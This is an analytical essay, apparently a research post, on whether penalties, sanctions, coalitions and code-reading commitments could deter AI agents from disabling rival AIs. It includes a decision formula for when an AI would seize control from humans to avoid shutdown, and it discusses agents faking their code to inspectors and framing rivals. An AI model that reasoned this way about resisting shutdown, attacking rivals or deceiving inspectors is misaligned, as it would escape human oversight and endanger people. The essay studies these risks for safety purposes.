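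The same function can tell us how large a financial penalty would deter A from attacking B. If victory would bring A practically unlimited wealth and failure would cost it D dollars, A holds back when:

p ≤ 1 − e^(−αD)

With α at 0.01, the loss needed is about $69 at p = 0.5, $253 at p = 0.92 and $461 at p = 0.99, however rich A already is. Measured in utility, the penalty still has to equal the gain multiplied by the odds, but bounded utility makes the gain so small for this kind of agent that a modest loss of money is enough.

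The amount needed depends heavily on the agent's preferences. If α were 10,000 times smaller, every dollar figure would be 10,000 times larger, so Forethought's $394 would become $3.94 million. Too much risk aversion can also make an agent steal. In Forethought's example, an AI steals $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success when it could cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Agents like that might never try to destroy each other but might constantly steal from each other.

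Forethought's proposal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. If the AI were sure of being paid, $70 would be enough, so doubt about payment accounts for most of the $394. Similarly, A would need more from coexistence if it doubted that B would leave it alone, and no amount would be enough if A thought peace was less likely than victory.

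CARA agents' utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so an outcome they dislike can be extremely bad for them. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. For this agent, some outcomes would be worse than being disabled. B might therefore deter it from an attack that was almost sure to succeed by threatening what it cares about, but B could also use the same threat to extort things from it.

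The other method that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention is a high rate of temporal discounting, which makes an agent care less about the distant future. Most of what A gains by removing a rival comes later, so heavy discounting brings V closer to N. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how much difference this can make when an AI decides whether to seize control from humans. The AI earns one unit of reward per time step, and at each step the humans shut it down with probability s. Seizing control costs C, always succeeds and ends the danger. If the AI multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step it has to wait, seizing control is worthwhile when:

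C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

If the AI faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step and its discount factor γ is 0.99, it would give up as much as 48.75 units of reward to gain control. With γ at 0.9, it would not seize control even if it gave up only the reward for the step spent on the attempt, because the later benefits would be worth less to it than that reward. The same calculation applies to A if the risk comes from a rival that might disable it rather than from humans. A penalty for failure cannot deter this attack, which is certain to succeed, but discounting still can.

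Discounting also weakens any penalty that arrives late. If retaliation worth 100 points comes 20 steps after a failed attack, it counts for 82 points today with γ at 0.99, but only 12 with γ at 0.9. A short-sighted agent would gain less from victory and give less weight to years of sanctions. As Saklakov notes, such an agent might also be bad at long-term tasks, which gives developers a reason to avoid building one.

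Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to be risk-averse. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with low stakes and then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option 2.45 per cent of the time before training and about 46 to 67 per cent of the time afterwards, depending on the training method. But even with the best method, it still passed up the safe option about a third of the time, and such a model could not be relied on to turn down a real chance of taking over.

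Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. On questions in unfamiliar formats, their best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, while models trained directly on gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. The method had no such advantage with the two Gemma models, and the larger of these was too cautious in every test near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, so training for bounded utility may also lead models to discount future rewards somewhat. Both studies used hypothetical choices, which are very different from a decision about whether to disable a rival.

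Only A's developer can shape A's preferences in training, and it has to do so before A becomes dangerous. People or agents with no say in A's training can still impose a penalty, and that may be their only option. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that bounded utility could make AI systems less likely to seek power, which a penalty for a failed attack on another AI would not do.

### If agents don't maximise expected utility

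Risk aversion alone is compatible with the attack condition, because V, N and F already reflect it. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), for example, still maximises expected utility. Rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin and the philosopher Lara Buchak developed in different forms, departs from expected utility maximisation because it lets an agent give its chance of the best outcome less weight than the probability of that outcome.

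Suppose A replaces p with p² when it considers an attack. A 92 per cent chance of victory then gets a weight of about 0.85, and the penalty needed falls from 575 to about 276. At p = 0.99, it falls from 4,950 to about 2,460. This cautious weighting roughly halves the penalty needed for attacks that are likely to succeed, but it doesn't change the basic problem. An agent that gave extra weight to its chance of victory would need an even larger penalty.

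A's choices might also depend on something other than outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent could be averse to seeking power and hold back even when seizing it would maximise expected utility. In that case no penalty would be needed. The paper also cautions that agents whose choices depend partly on such considerations might still, on balance, be more likely to choose options that give them more power. An aversion that stops A from attacking directly might not stop it from provoking B or buying up the computing power B needs.

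Real agents can also only approximate the calculation, because exactly maximising expected utility is usually too hard to compute, as Forethought notes. Rough approximation could matter a great deal when success is likely, because an agent that treats a 99 per cent chance as a certainty will ignore even a penalty of 4,950. The formula is a better guide to which way a penalty pushes an agent than to exactly how large a penalty will stop it.

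### Whether failure is much worse than not attacking

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's next model undermines the idea that an attacker has much to lose. Both the leader and the laggard can attack, defend or pursue other goals, so there are more outcomes to rank. Victory is still the best, and permanent disablement is the worst. The second-best outcome for an agent is to pursue other goals without being attacked. A successful defence and a failed attack rank slightly lower, because both lead to long hostility with the rival.

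If a failed attack is only slightly worse than peace, the penalty, L, is small. Suppose peace is worth 50 points, and a successful defence and a failed attack are each worth 48. The penalty is two points, so A attacks whenever its chance of success is above 2/52, or about 4 per cent. This fits the claim that attackers will almost always attack, and it means the ordinary consequences of failure deter almost nobody.

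The leader also has no reason to defend itself in this model, because a successful defence gives it 48 points, while an attack gives it 48 at worst and 100 at best. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore conclude that letting agents choose their roles makes little strategic difference. That would no longer be true if costly failure worked as they intend, with a failed attack destroying the leader and leaving it with 0 points. An attack with a 40 per cent chance of success would then be worth 40 points, and the leader would do better to defend itself.

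If the laggard, B, spends its time preparing an attack, the leader, A, may strike first and disable it while it has no defence. B therefore has a strong reason not to attack, but A, which has the better chance of success, faces only a mild penalty. If neither agent knew which was ahead, both would have to consider that the other might strike first, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend increasing uncertainty about which agent is ahead.

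Under their ranking, a penalty for failure does little to deter a confident leader. If A's chance of success is at least 0.92, as in their example, and disablement is the worst that can happen to it, A will hold back only if coexistence is worth at least 92 per cent as much as victory. They expect victory to be worth far more than coexistence, so on these assumptions no penalty for failure could deter A by itself. A less confident leader would be easier to stop. At p = 0.3, a penalty of about 21 points would be enough. But a hostile relationship with B lowers A's payoff by only two points in the example above, so nearly all of that penalty would have to come from something else.

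## What a failed attacker would lose, and who would impose the loss

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein name several possible sources of the rest of the penalty. An agent whose attack fails could lose its trade with the victim, suffer retaliation, fight a long and damaging war, or face sanctions from other agents. The victim can stop trading, retaliate or keep fighting only if it survives, but other agents can impose sanctions even if the attacker wins. The numbers in this section are again illustrative.

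### What the victim can do

The end of trade hurts A only if A was gaining from it, which requires A and B to have different comparative advantages. An agent has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner would. Suppose that in an hour A can make ten chip designs or ten programs, while B can make two designs or six programs. A is better at both, but A gives up one design for each program it makes, while B gives up only a third of a design. If B trades two programs for one of A's designs, A gives up one design instead of the two it would have given up to make the programs itself. If B were a copy of A on similar machines, both would give up the same amount of one good to make the other, and neither would gain by trading. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more trade, and a larger penalty, among agents that differ from one another.

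The loss lasts only until A finds another supplier or learns to make the goods itself. If trade with B is worth two points a month to A, and A needs ten months to replace B, a failed attack loses A 20 points. An agent that could quickly train itself in B's speciality would lose much less.

Comparative advantage also gives A no reason to spare B if an attack would succeed. In the example, A gains at most three designs an hour from trade, because it trades three designs for B's six programs instead of giving up six designs to make the programs itself. If A captured B's machines and could run its own software on them just as well, it could make another ten designs an hour.

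Retaliation requires B to have a force that survives the attack and can get past A's defences. In the timing model, B would usually be too late. Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare, a defence takes 30, and B starts five days after A. B's defence is ready on day 35, and A's attack fails on day 40. If B began preparing a counterattack as soon as it finished its defence, it could strike on day 75. But A can begin its own defence on day 40 and finish on day 70. A's margin always equals B's lag, because each agent must prepare one attack and one defence, and A started earlier.

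B could do better by preparing its defence and its counterattack at the same time, as long as this didn't delay the defence past day 40. It could also do A some lesser harm, such as wrecking a data centre, or strike while A was short of resources after its failed attack. Retaliation is therefore a serious threat mainly when B has prepared for it in advance.

A's loss from a long war is what it spends beyond its peacetime defences. If A would spend 10 points a year guarding against B in peacetime and 14 at war, it loses only 4 points a year by fighting. A long war is also less of a deterrent if A expects to win. If A has a 10 per cent chance of disabling B each month, it has a 52 per cent chance of doing so within seven months. A stands to lose more from war if there is a third agent, C, because C can put all its resources into growth while A and B fight. A might then beat B but be overtaken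 by C.

### When bystanders punish the winner

If other agents, such as C, D and E, would punish A equally whether it won or lost, the penalty only has to reach p(V − N) to deter A. With p at 0.92 and a gain from victory (V − N) of 50, that is 46, compared with 575 if A is punished only when it loses.

The survivors might not punish winners and losers equally. If A loses S points after a successful attack and L points after a failed one, it holds back when:

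pS + (1 − p)L ≥ p(V − N)

If a failed attacker loses everything it has, L is 50, and with p at 0.92, S must still be at least 45.7. If A loses nothing by failing, S must be 50. The penalty for failing therefore makes very little difference to a confident attacker, and almost all the deterrence has to come from the threat to punish it after it has won. Punishing A is also hardest then, because it controls B's machines as well as its own.

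An attacker that can defeat all its rivals at once escapes this threat. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model with many agents, an attacker goes after every other agent, and the attack fails if any of them survives. Suppose A has four rivals and a 92 per cent chance against each. If the four results are independent, A has a 72 per cent chance of beating them all. For the same gain of 50, the failure penalty needed to deter it is then 126 instead of 575. But if all four rely on the same vulnerable software, A's chance of beating them all could still be 92 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making agents more varied, so that one plan of attack won't work against all of them.

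Even if each attack succeeds or fails independently, A has a 97 per cent chance of disabling at least three of its four rivals. Disabling only three is a failure in the model, but it would leave A with just one rival able to punish it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention in a footnote that such partial victories might be very rewarding, and leave open how an agent would value them.

### Whether more agents mean larger penalties

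Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it plausible that a failed attacker would lose more when there are more agents, since more parties could impose sanctions after a failed attack on one target. They can't test this with their multi-agent model, because an attacker in that model attacks everyone, leaving no bystanders to impose sanctions.

More agents could make some losses smaller. If ten agents sell what B sells, A can easily buy from another agent instead. There is some evidence of this effect among states. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) cites research by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig on trade and military disputes between 1950 and 2000. When two countries traded more with each other, they were less likely to enter a dispute. When one of them traded more with the rest of the world, war between the two became more likely, perhaps because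 that country had less to lose from a break with the other. These are correlations, and AI agents may trade very differently from states, but the findings are a reason to doubt that a larger market always gives an attacker more to lose.

Agents that impose sanctions also lose something by doing so. A bystander that stops trading with A gives up its own gains from that trade, and one that attacks A may suffer retaliation. Suppose C, D and E can each impose one sanction. An agent loses three points by imposing it, but each sanction discourages later attacks, which gains each of the three agents two points. If all three impose sanctions, each ends up three points ahead. If only D and E do, C ends up four points ahead. Each agent does better by not imposing a sanction, whatever the others do, so nobody imposes one.

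Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this free-rider problem in human groups, where people who punish cheats provide a public good that others can enjoy without contributing. They note that even if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, the practice cannot spread beyond a modest share of the group. Yet Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) write in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that people punish cheats even when they will never meet them again. AI agents may not have the same inclination unless their training gives it to them.

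Each bystander may be less willing to act when there are more of them. If there are two, each has good reason to fear that it is A's next target, while one of ten may expect A to pick someone else. If each of two bystanders would impose sanctions with a probability of 0.9, and each of ten with a probability of 0.15, A can expect 1.8 sanctions from the two and 1.5 from the ten. Adding bystanders raises the expected penalty only if their willingness to act falls by a smaller factor than their number grows.

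A powerful attacker might also ignore sanctions from a single bystander. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* includes a version of punishment that works only when enough of an offender's neighbours act together. If it took five agents to hurt A, four could punish it at a loss to themselves and achieve nothing, so each would want to know that the others would join in.

### Punishing agents that don't punish

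In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated one possible solution, which he called a metanorm. Agents punish both offenders and anyone who sees an offence and lets it pass. Each of 20 agents can gain three points by committing an offence that takes one point from every other agent. An agent that sees the offence can give up two points to take nine from the offender. Strategies that score well spread to the next generation. Without the metanorm, agents tend to stop punishing and offend freely. With it, an agent that ignores an offence also risks losing nine points. Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and in every run the agents kept punishing and rarely offended.

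Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always held after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once offences were rare, other agents were unlikely to see the few that remained. An agent that did see one could ignore it with little risk of being noticed. Agents that didn't punish then did slightly better, punishment became less common, and offending became profitable again. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for an offence from three points to ten, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent offences exposed the agents that failed to punish.

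Successful deterrence could weaken itself in the same way. If no AI agent has attacked another for years, nobody can tell which of them would still accept losses to punish an attack. *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (2012) describes a similar drift in a model where punishers put less effort into punishing whenever offenders aren't spreading. But other AI agents would find it hard to overlook the permanent loss of B, even if they weren't sure who was responsible. Agents that can plan ahead, unlike Axelrod's, might also stay ready to punish because they understood what would happen if they didn't.

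Another drawback of metanorms is that they can sustain harmful norms. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that a group can sustain almost any norm if it punishes both offenders and those who fail to punish them. The norm could be to leave other agents alone, but it could equally be to help destroy whichever agent is weakest. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) considers groups in which punishers target cooperators.

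That paper also gives a condition under which cooperators who punish do better than defectors:

P × (share of punishers) > K × (share of defectors) + C

Here P is the harm that punishment does to a defector, K is what the punisher loses by inflicting it, and C is what an agent loses by cooperating. If P is 10, K is 2, C is 1 and the group contains only punishers and defectors, punishers do better than defectors when they make up more than a quarter of the group and worse when they make up less. Among AI agents, which norm prevails might therefore depend on what the earliest agents happened to enforce.

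Agents could instead withhold help from those with a bad record, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, 2025) notes that this can uphold a norm without requiring agents to punish others at a short-term loss to themselves. Bystanders would lose little by refusing to give A free assistance. But if they traded with A for mutual gain, they would lose that gain by refusing to trade, and any agent that broke the embargo could charge A a higher price.

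### Putting retaliation to a vote

Agents could instead set up a joint force in advance and agree on a rule for using it. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition of states that owns its means of retaliation collectively. After an attack, each member votes to retaliate with some probability. Members may also vote to retaliate when the suspect has done nothing, for example because they mistake an accident for an attack. The coalition retaliates if it gets enough votes. In Aambø's model, a potential attacker gains a benefit if the coalition does not retaliate and suffers a cost if it does. It attacks only when:

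chance of retaliation < benefit / (benefit + cost)

In one of Aambø's cases, each of four members votes to retaliate 60 per cent of the time after an attack and 20 per cent of the time when there has been none. The two chances of retaliation in the table follow from his formula. The last column uses them to calculate the smallest penalty that would deter agent A, with p at 0.92 and a gain of 50, if the coalition punishes winners and losers alike. Since the coalition might punish A by mistake even if it doesn't attack, the penalty must be at least 46 (0.92 × 50) divided by the difference between A's chances of punishment with and without an attack.

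| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation if A attacks | Chance of retaliation if A doesn't attack | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 97% | 59% | 120 |
| 2 of 4 | 82% | 18% | 72 |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | 3% | 103 |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 359 |

If one vote is enough, the coalition will almost certainly punish A for attacking, but it will probably punish A for doing nothing as well, so A gains little by holding back. If all four have to agree, as NATO members do on shared policies, A has an 87 per cent chance of getting away with an attack. Two votes work best here because they give the largest difference between A's chance of being punished for attacking and its chance of being punished for doing nothing. Aambø uses the same measure and finds that two votes, which he calls the majority rule although two is only half of four, usually work best for four equal members.

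A failed attacker has only 50 points to lose, and some of these penalties are larger than that. If the coalition's retaliation instead destroyed A, leaving it with nothing, A would not attack under the rules that require one or two votes. It would still attack under the other two rules, though the three-vote rule comes close to deterring it.

Averaged over 13 of Aambø's cases, the two-vote rule leads to retaliation 92 per cent of the time after an attack and 12 per cent of the time without one. An attacker would need a benefit about 11.5 times as large as the loss from retaliation. These results depend on members voting honestly and independently, and Aambø calls independence highly unlikely in a real coalition. Several AI agents built on the same model might all misread the evidence the same way. If the four agents in the table always voted alike, every rule would perform the same as a single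 vote, with retaliation 60 per cent of the time after an attack and 20 per cent without one, and the penalty needed would be 115.

The assumption that members vote honestly also rules out the free-rider problem. A member might otherwise vote against retaliation to keep trading with A, or for fear that A would hit back at those who voted in favour. A joint force helps only if it can act without further contributions from members that have changed their minds.

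### Coalitions that form to attack

Bystanders might also join the attacker, and Jackson and Nei's model of alliances between countries shows why this is hard to prevent. In their model, a country and any of its allies can attack a target, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is greater than the defenders' strength multiplied by γ, a number above 1 if defending is easier than attacking. A network of alliances is "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

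- No country is open to a successful attack.
- No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance.
- Every existing alliance is necessary, so that dropping it would leave both its members open to attack.

With three equally strong agents, A, B and C, and γ set to 1, no arrangement of alliances is war-stable. If there are no alliances, no agent can defeat another, but A and C could form an alliance and defeat B. If A and C are already allies, B is vulnerable from the start. If B is allied with each of the others, it can join either one to attack the other. If all three are allies, any two can still attack the third.

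Jackson and Nei find that the problem is general, because countries that keep only the alliances they need have few defenders, and some of their allies may be able to combine against them. The exception is when every country can defend itself without allies, as might happen if all had nuclear weapons. The only stable network then has no alliances. In the three-agent example, this happens when γ is at least 2. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a completed defence protects an agent from every attacker, so their agents reach this position once all their defences are complete. Until then, two agents could still combine against a third.

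Trade can make peace stable in Jackson and Nei's model. Suppose three allied agents all trade with each other, and each trading relationship is worth ten points to each partner. If two of them conquered the third, each would gain eight points but lose the ten from trading with it, so all three could remain allies. If trade were worth only five points, each attacker would gain three points overall. Trade also gives agents a reason to keep alliances they don't need for defence, so a victim has more potential defenders.

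The historical record fits this account. According to Jackson and Nei, wars per pair of countries per year fell from 0.00056 between 1820 and 1959 to 0.00005 between 1960 and 2000. The average country had about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and about 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. World exports rose from 7.1 per cent of output in 1950 to 25.3 per cent in 2012. Incomes and the number of democracies also grew in these years, and Jackson and Nei say the figures don't prove causation.

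Some of the model applies well to AI agents. They could form coalitions to attack if they could communicate and agree on how to share the gains, and they might do both much faster than governments. Alliances might also take almost no resources to maintain, but that wouldn't be enough to prevent attacks. In the three-agent example, any two agents could still attack the third even if all three were allies.

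Other assumptions are more doubtful. Jackson and Nei take military strength as given, and in their model the stronger side always wins. If AI agents' capabilities changed from month to month, a coalition too weak to attack in one month might be strong enough in the next. The model also assumes that allies always help a victim when they can save it, which leaves out free-riding.

AI agents may differ from countries most in how conquest compares with trade. A country that conquers another has to govern its people and often damages what it wanted to take. An AI agent that captured a rival's machines intact could run its own software on them immediately, so trade would have to be very valuable to make attacking the worse choice.

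## Whether the threat would be believed and the attacker identified

A penalty deters A only if A expects it to follow a failed attack. Suppose A has attacked B and failed, and hitting back would lose B 10 points. Hitting back would not undo the attack, so if B considers only what happens from now on, it may do better to leave A alone. If A can foresee this, it will ignore the threat from the start. Other agents that promised to help punish A may back out for the same reason, and each may also be tempted to leave the work to the others. A also has little to fear if nobody can tell who attacked. All the points and probabilities assigned to A, B and other agents below are illustrations.

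### Reasons to carry out a threat

A victim might retaliate to disrupt an ongoing attack, protect its reputation or take revenge, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky note in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). The desire for revenge makes human threats easier to believe, but developers might see it as a fault in an AI agent and train it away.

Protecting its reputation is sometimes enough reason for B to hit back. Suppose hitting back loses B 10 points but reduces the chance of another attack from 50 to 10 per cent, and another attack would lose B 30 points on average. Hitting back then saves B 12 points on average, more than the 10 it loses. If hitting back reduced the chance only to 20 per cent, it would save nine points and B would end up worse off. A reputation for hitting back is also worth less if the rivalry will soon be over, for example because A will be too strong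 to resist within a few months.

Reputations also depend on lasting identities. If B's developer replaces it with a new version every few months, rivals may not know whether the new version would retaliate as the old one did.

B could instead give up its choice over whether to retaliate. Armed forces do something similar when they announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who violate it, or when they authorise commanders in advance to retaliate without asking civilian leaders (pre-delegation). B could hide a simple program on machines outside its own data centres and have it wreck A's power supplies if B ever stopped sending a signal.

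Such a device could punish A even if A's attack succeeded. If it always worked, the penalty needed to deter an attack with a 92 per cent chance of success would fall from 575 points to 46, the same as when bystanders punish attackers whether they win or lose. But if B has a 1 per cent chance each month of going silent for an innocent reason, such as a power cut, there is an 11 per cent chance that the device will strike A within a year even though A has not attacked. B also has to convince A that the device exists without helping A to find it.

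Committing to retaliate more often is not always better. In an example from Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's 2018 draft of the same paper, a victim may find ambiguous or strong evidence of an attack. Ambiguous evidence turns up a third of the time whether or not anyone has attacked. Strong evidence turns up half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time without one. A victim that decides after seeing the evidence retaliates half the time after either kind. A victim that can commit beforehand does better by ignoring ambiguous evidence and retaliating three quarters of the time after strong evidence.

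Under that commitment, an attack raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by 25 percentage points (0.75 × (1/2 − 1/6)), compared with 17 points without it. Retaliating after ambiguous evidence adds nothing to deterrence, because a potential attacker is equally likely to suffer retaliation whether or not it attacks. B's hidden device has this weakness if it cannot distinguish an attack from a power cut.

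### Agents that read each other's code

AI agents might be able to make commitments that people can't, because one program can read another's code before it decides what to do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs read each other before acting. The players are in equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

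Suppose A and B are equally advanced, and each can either attack or hold back. The table gives A's expected payoff first and then B's:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 20, 76 |
| A attacks | 76, 20 | 35, 35 |

If neither agent can read the other's code, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 35. If they can read each other's code, both can submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. Both then hold back and get 50. If A submitted any other program, B's program would attack, and A would get at most 35.

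B's threat is credible here because B never has to decide whether punishing A is still worthwhile. Its program responds to A's code before any attack takes place, so the threat doesn't depend on B surviving an attack. But B must have its own attack ready by the time it reads A's code. A laggard in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model usually wouldn't have one ready, so program equilibrium suits evenly matched agents better than a leader and a laggard.

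Requiring identical code is also fragile, since one extra space in either program would make them attack each other. Caspar Oesterheld, another computer scientist, proposed a more robust program in 2019. It holds back with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs will hold back even if different programmers wrote them differently.

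The harder problem is knowing what the other agent is running. An agent built on a language model consists largely of billions of numbers, from which nobody can reliably predict what it would do in a crisis. A could also show B a peaceful program while running another, or replace the program after B had inspected it. Some chips can certify which code they are running, but A might have other machines that B doesn't know about. A may also refuse to reveal its code because B could search it for security flaws that would make an attack more likely to succeed.

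Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a commitment that addresses replacement. He considers how the United States could assure China that it wouldn't use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. The specifications for US AI models could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney thinks the United States might be reluctant to restrict itself this much. An AI agent might be reluctant too, and B would still have to check that A's specification actually governed A's behaviour.

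### Racing to commit first

Peace is not the only program equilibrium in the example. Suppose A submits a program that attacks B 40 per cent of the time if B's program always tolerates this, and every time otherwise. If B's program tolerates it, A expects 60.4 points and B expects 38. B does badly, but it would get at most 35 by submitting any other program. B's program can also hold A to the arrangement by attacking if A's program departs from it.

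If A can commit itself to this program before B has committed to anything, B's best response is to accept, but B has the same incentive to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, called this a "commitment race" in 2019. An agent that takes time to think risks letting its rival commit first, so it may commit before considering what happens if both do. If A and B both demanded the better side of the bargain and attacked when they didn't get it, each would end up with 35 points.

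B could try to protect itself by committing never to give in to such demands. That works only if A learns of the commitment before making its own, so B also has to hurry. A commitment to punish attacks is less dangerous than a demand for concessions, because both agents can make one without coming into conflict. But A and B would have to agree on what counts as an attack, and each might try to settle the definition in its own favour before the other could object.

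### What mistakes do to the penalty

Even punishment that is certain to follow an attack fails to deter if it falls on the wrong agent. When only A and B exist, B can usually work out who attacked it, although it might mistake an accident or human hackers for A. With more agents, B and its allies have to choose among several suspects.

Suppose the others identify a failed attacker with probability a and then impose the penalty L. If A holds back, they may still punish it, with probability f, for an accident or for someone else's attack. If they never punish a winner, A holds back when:

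L[(1 − p)a − f] ≥ p(V − N)

The expression in square brackets is how much attacking raises A's chance of punishment. With p and a both at 0.5 and a gain from victory (V − N) of 50, attacking raises that chance by 25 percentage points if f is zero, and L must be at least 100. If f is 0.1, attacking raises the chance by only 15 points, and L must be at least about 167.

| Chance of identifying a failed attacker (a) | Chance of punishing an innocent agent (f) | Penalty needed at p = 0.5 | Penalty needed at p = 0.92 |
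|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 575 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 1,150 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 114 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 167 | no penalty is enough |

Punishing innocent agents by mistake weakens deterrence much more when the attacker is confident of success. If A has a 92 per cent chance of success and an even chance of escaping blame for a failure, its chance of being punished for attacking is only 4 per cent. If innocent agents have a 10 per cent chance of being punished, A is less likely to be punished if it attacks than if it holds back, and a heavier penalty gives it even more reason to attack.

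Deterrence here also depends on how much A can lose. If A has only 50 points to lose and the others always identify a failed attacker, they can deter attacks with up to a 50 per cent chance of success. If they identify the attacker half the time, that maximum falls to 33 per cent. If they also punish innocent agents 10 per cent of the time, it falls to 27 per cent.

### How one aggressive suspect encourages the others

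The values of a and f depend partly on how the suspects behave, although the formula treats them as fixed. In Baliga and colleagues' model, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to attack a single defender. The defender then sees evidence that may lead it to perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong attacker. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when confident enough of a suspect's guilt.

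Suppose someone attacks B, the evidence fits A and C equally well, and B retaliates against any suspect who is at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If A and C are equally likely to attack, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and B retaliates against both. If C becomes four times as likely to attack as A, the probability that C is guilty rises to 80 per cent and the probability that A is guilty falls to 20 per cent. A can then attack without facing retaliation, even though its goals and abilities have not changed.

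A's extra attacks then take some suspicion off C, which makes C bolder. Baliga and colleagues prove that this still settles at a single level of aggression for each attacker. Suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another, so if both doubled their attacks, the defender would have no less reason to suspect either. By contrast, models of crime waves often have several possible outcomes, because more crime overstretches the police and so makes further crime safer.

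States have used each other's reputations in this way. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. The investigators sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

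Better detection can make matters worse if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues' 2018 draft gives an example with two attackers, here called A and C, and a defender who retaliates only when at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first the defender misses a third of A's attacks. One kind of clue usually points to A, and another appears only when C attacks. A attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and C at 50 per cent.

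The defender then learns to detect all of A's attacks, but the ones it used to miss leave the same clue as C's. When it finds that clue, it can no longer be sure that C is guilty, so C attacks at every opportunity. Because C attacks more often, the clue that usually points to A also becomes less reliable. Even if A attacks at every opportunity, the defender is only 67 per cent sure that A is guilty when it finds this second clue, so A attacks every time too.

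In the model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it fails to detect attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues also advise a defender who can commit in advance to concentrate on the attackers it can most easily deter, even if they are not the most aggressive. If C's attacks are easy to trace and C has a lot to lose, a threat against C may be more useful than one against a more aggressive agent with little to lose.

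AI agents could be especially hard to tell apart. If A and C run on the same underlying model, they may write similar code and make similar mistakes. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an advanced AI could also imitate another country's coding style and way of operating. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the most tempting agents to imitate are the most aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easiest to detect and attribute. Rivals therefore have more reason to frame an agent that develops a reputation for aggression.

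Some agents might attack to get a rival punished. The 2018 draft includes such "provocateurs", and when there are only two suspects, a stronger desire to provoke makes both attack more often. C might be too weak to disable A itself, but it could stage a failed attack on B and leave traces of A's software so that B's allies disable A. The harsher the penalty for a failed attack, the more C would gain by framing A for one.

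In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender always survives to examine the evidence. But if A permanently disables B, it may also destroy B's records. Agents that wanted others to avenge them would need to keep copies of their records with several parties, preferably ones an attacker couldn't reach in the same strike.

### Attackers who can't afford to be seen

In the cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied "covert" adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. In their setting, several parties want to compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a dishonest party either still follows the agreed procedure or will do anything to cheat.

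Aumann and Lindell's security guarantee includes a "deterrence factor", ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. If an undetected cheat gains G and a detected one loses D, cheating doesn't pay when:

D ≥ G(1 − ε)/ε

The loss must be at least four times the gain when ε is 0.2, but only equal to it when ε is 0.5. This is the same rule as for the failure penalty, with the chance of escaping detection replacing the chance of success. Detection can therefore deter even when it is uncertain, as long as a serious loss follows.

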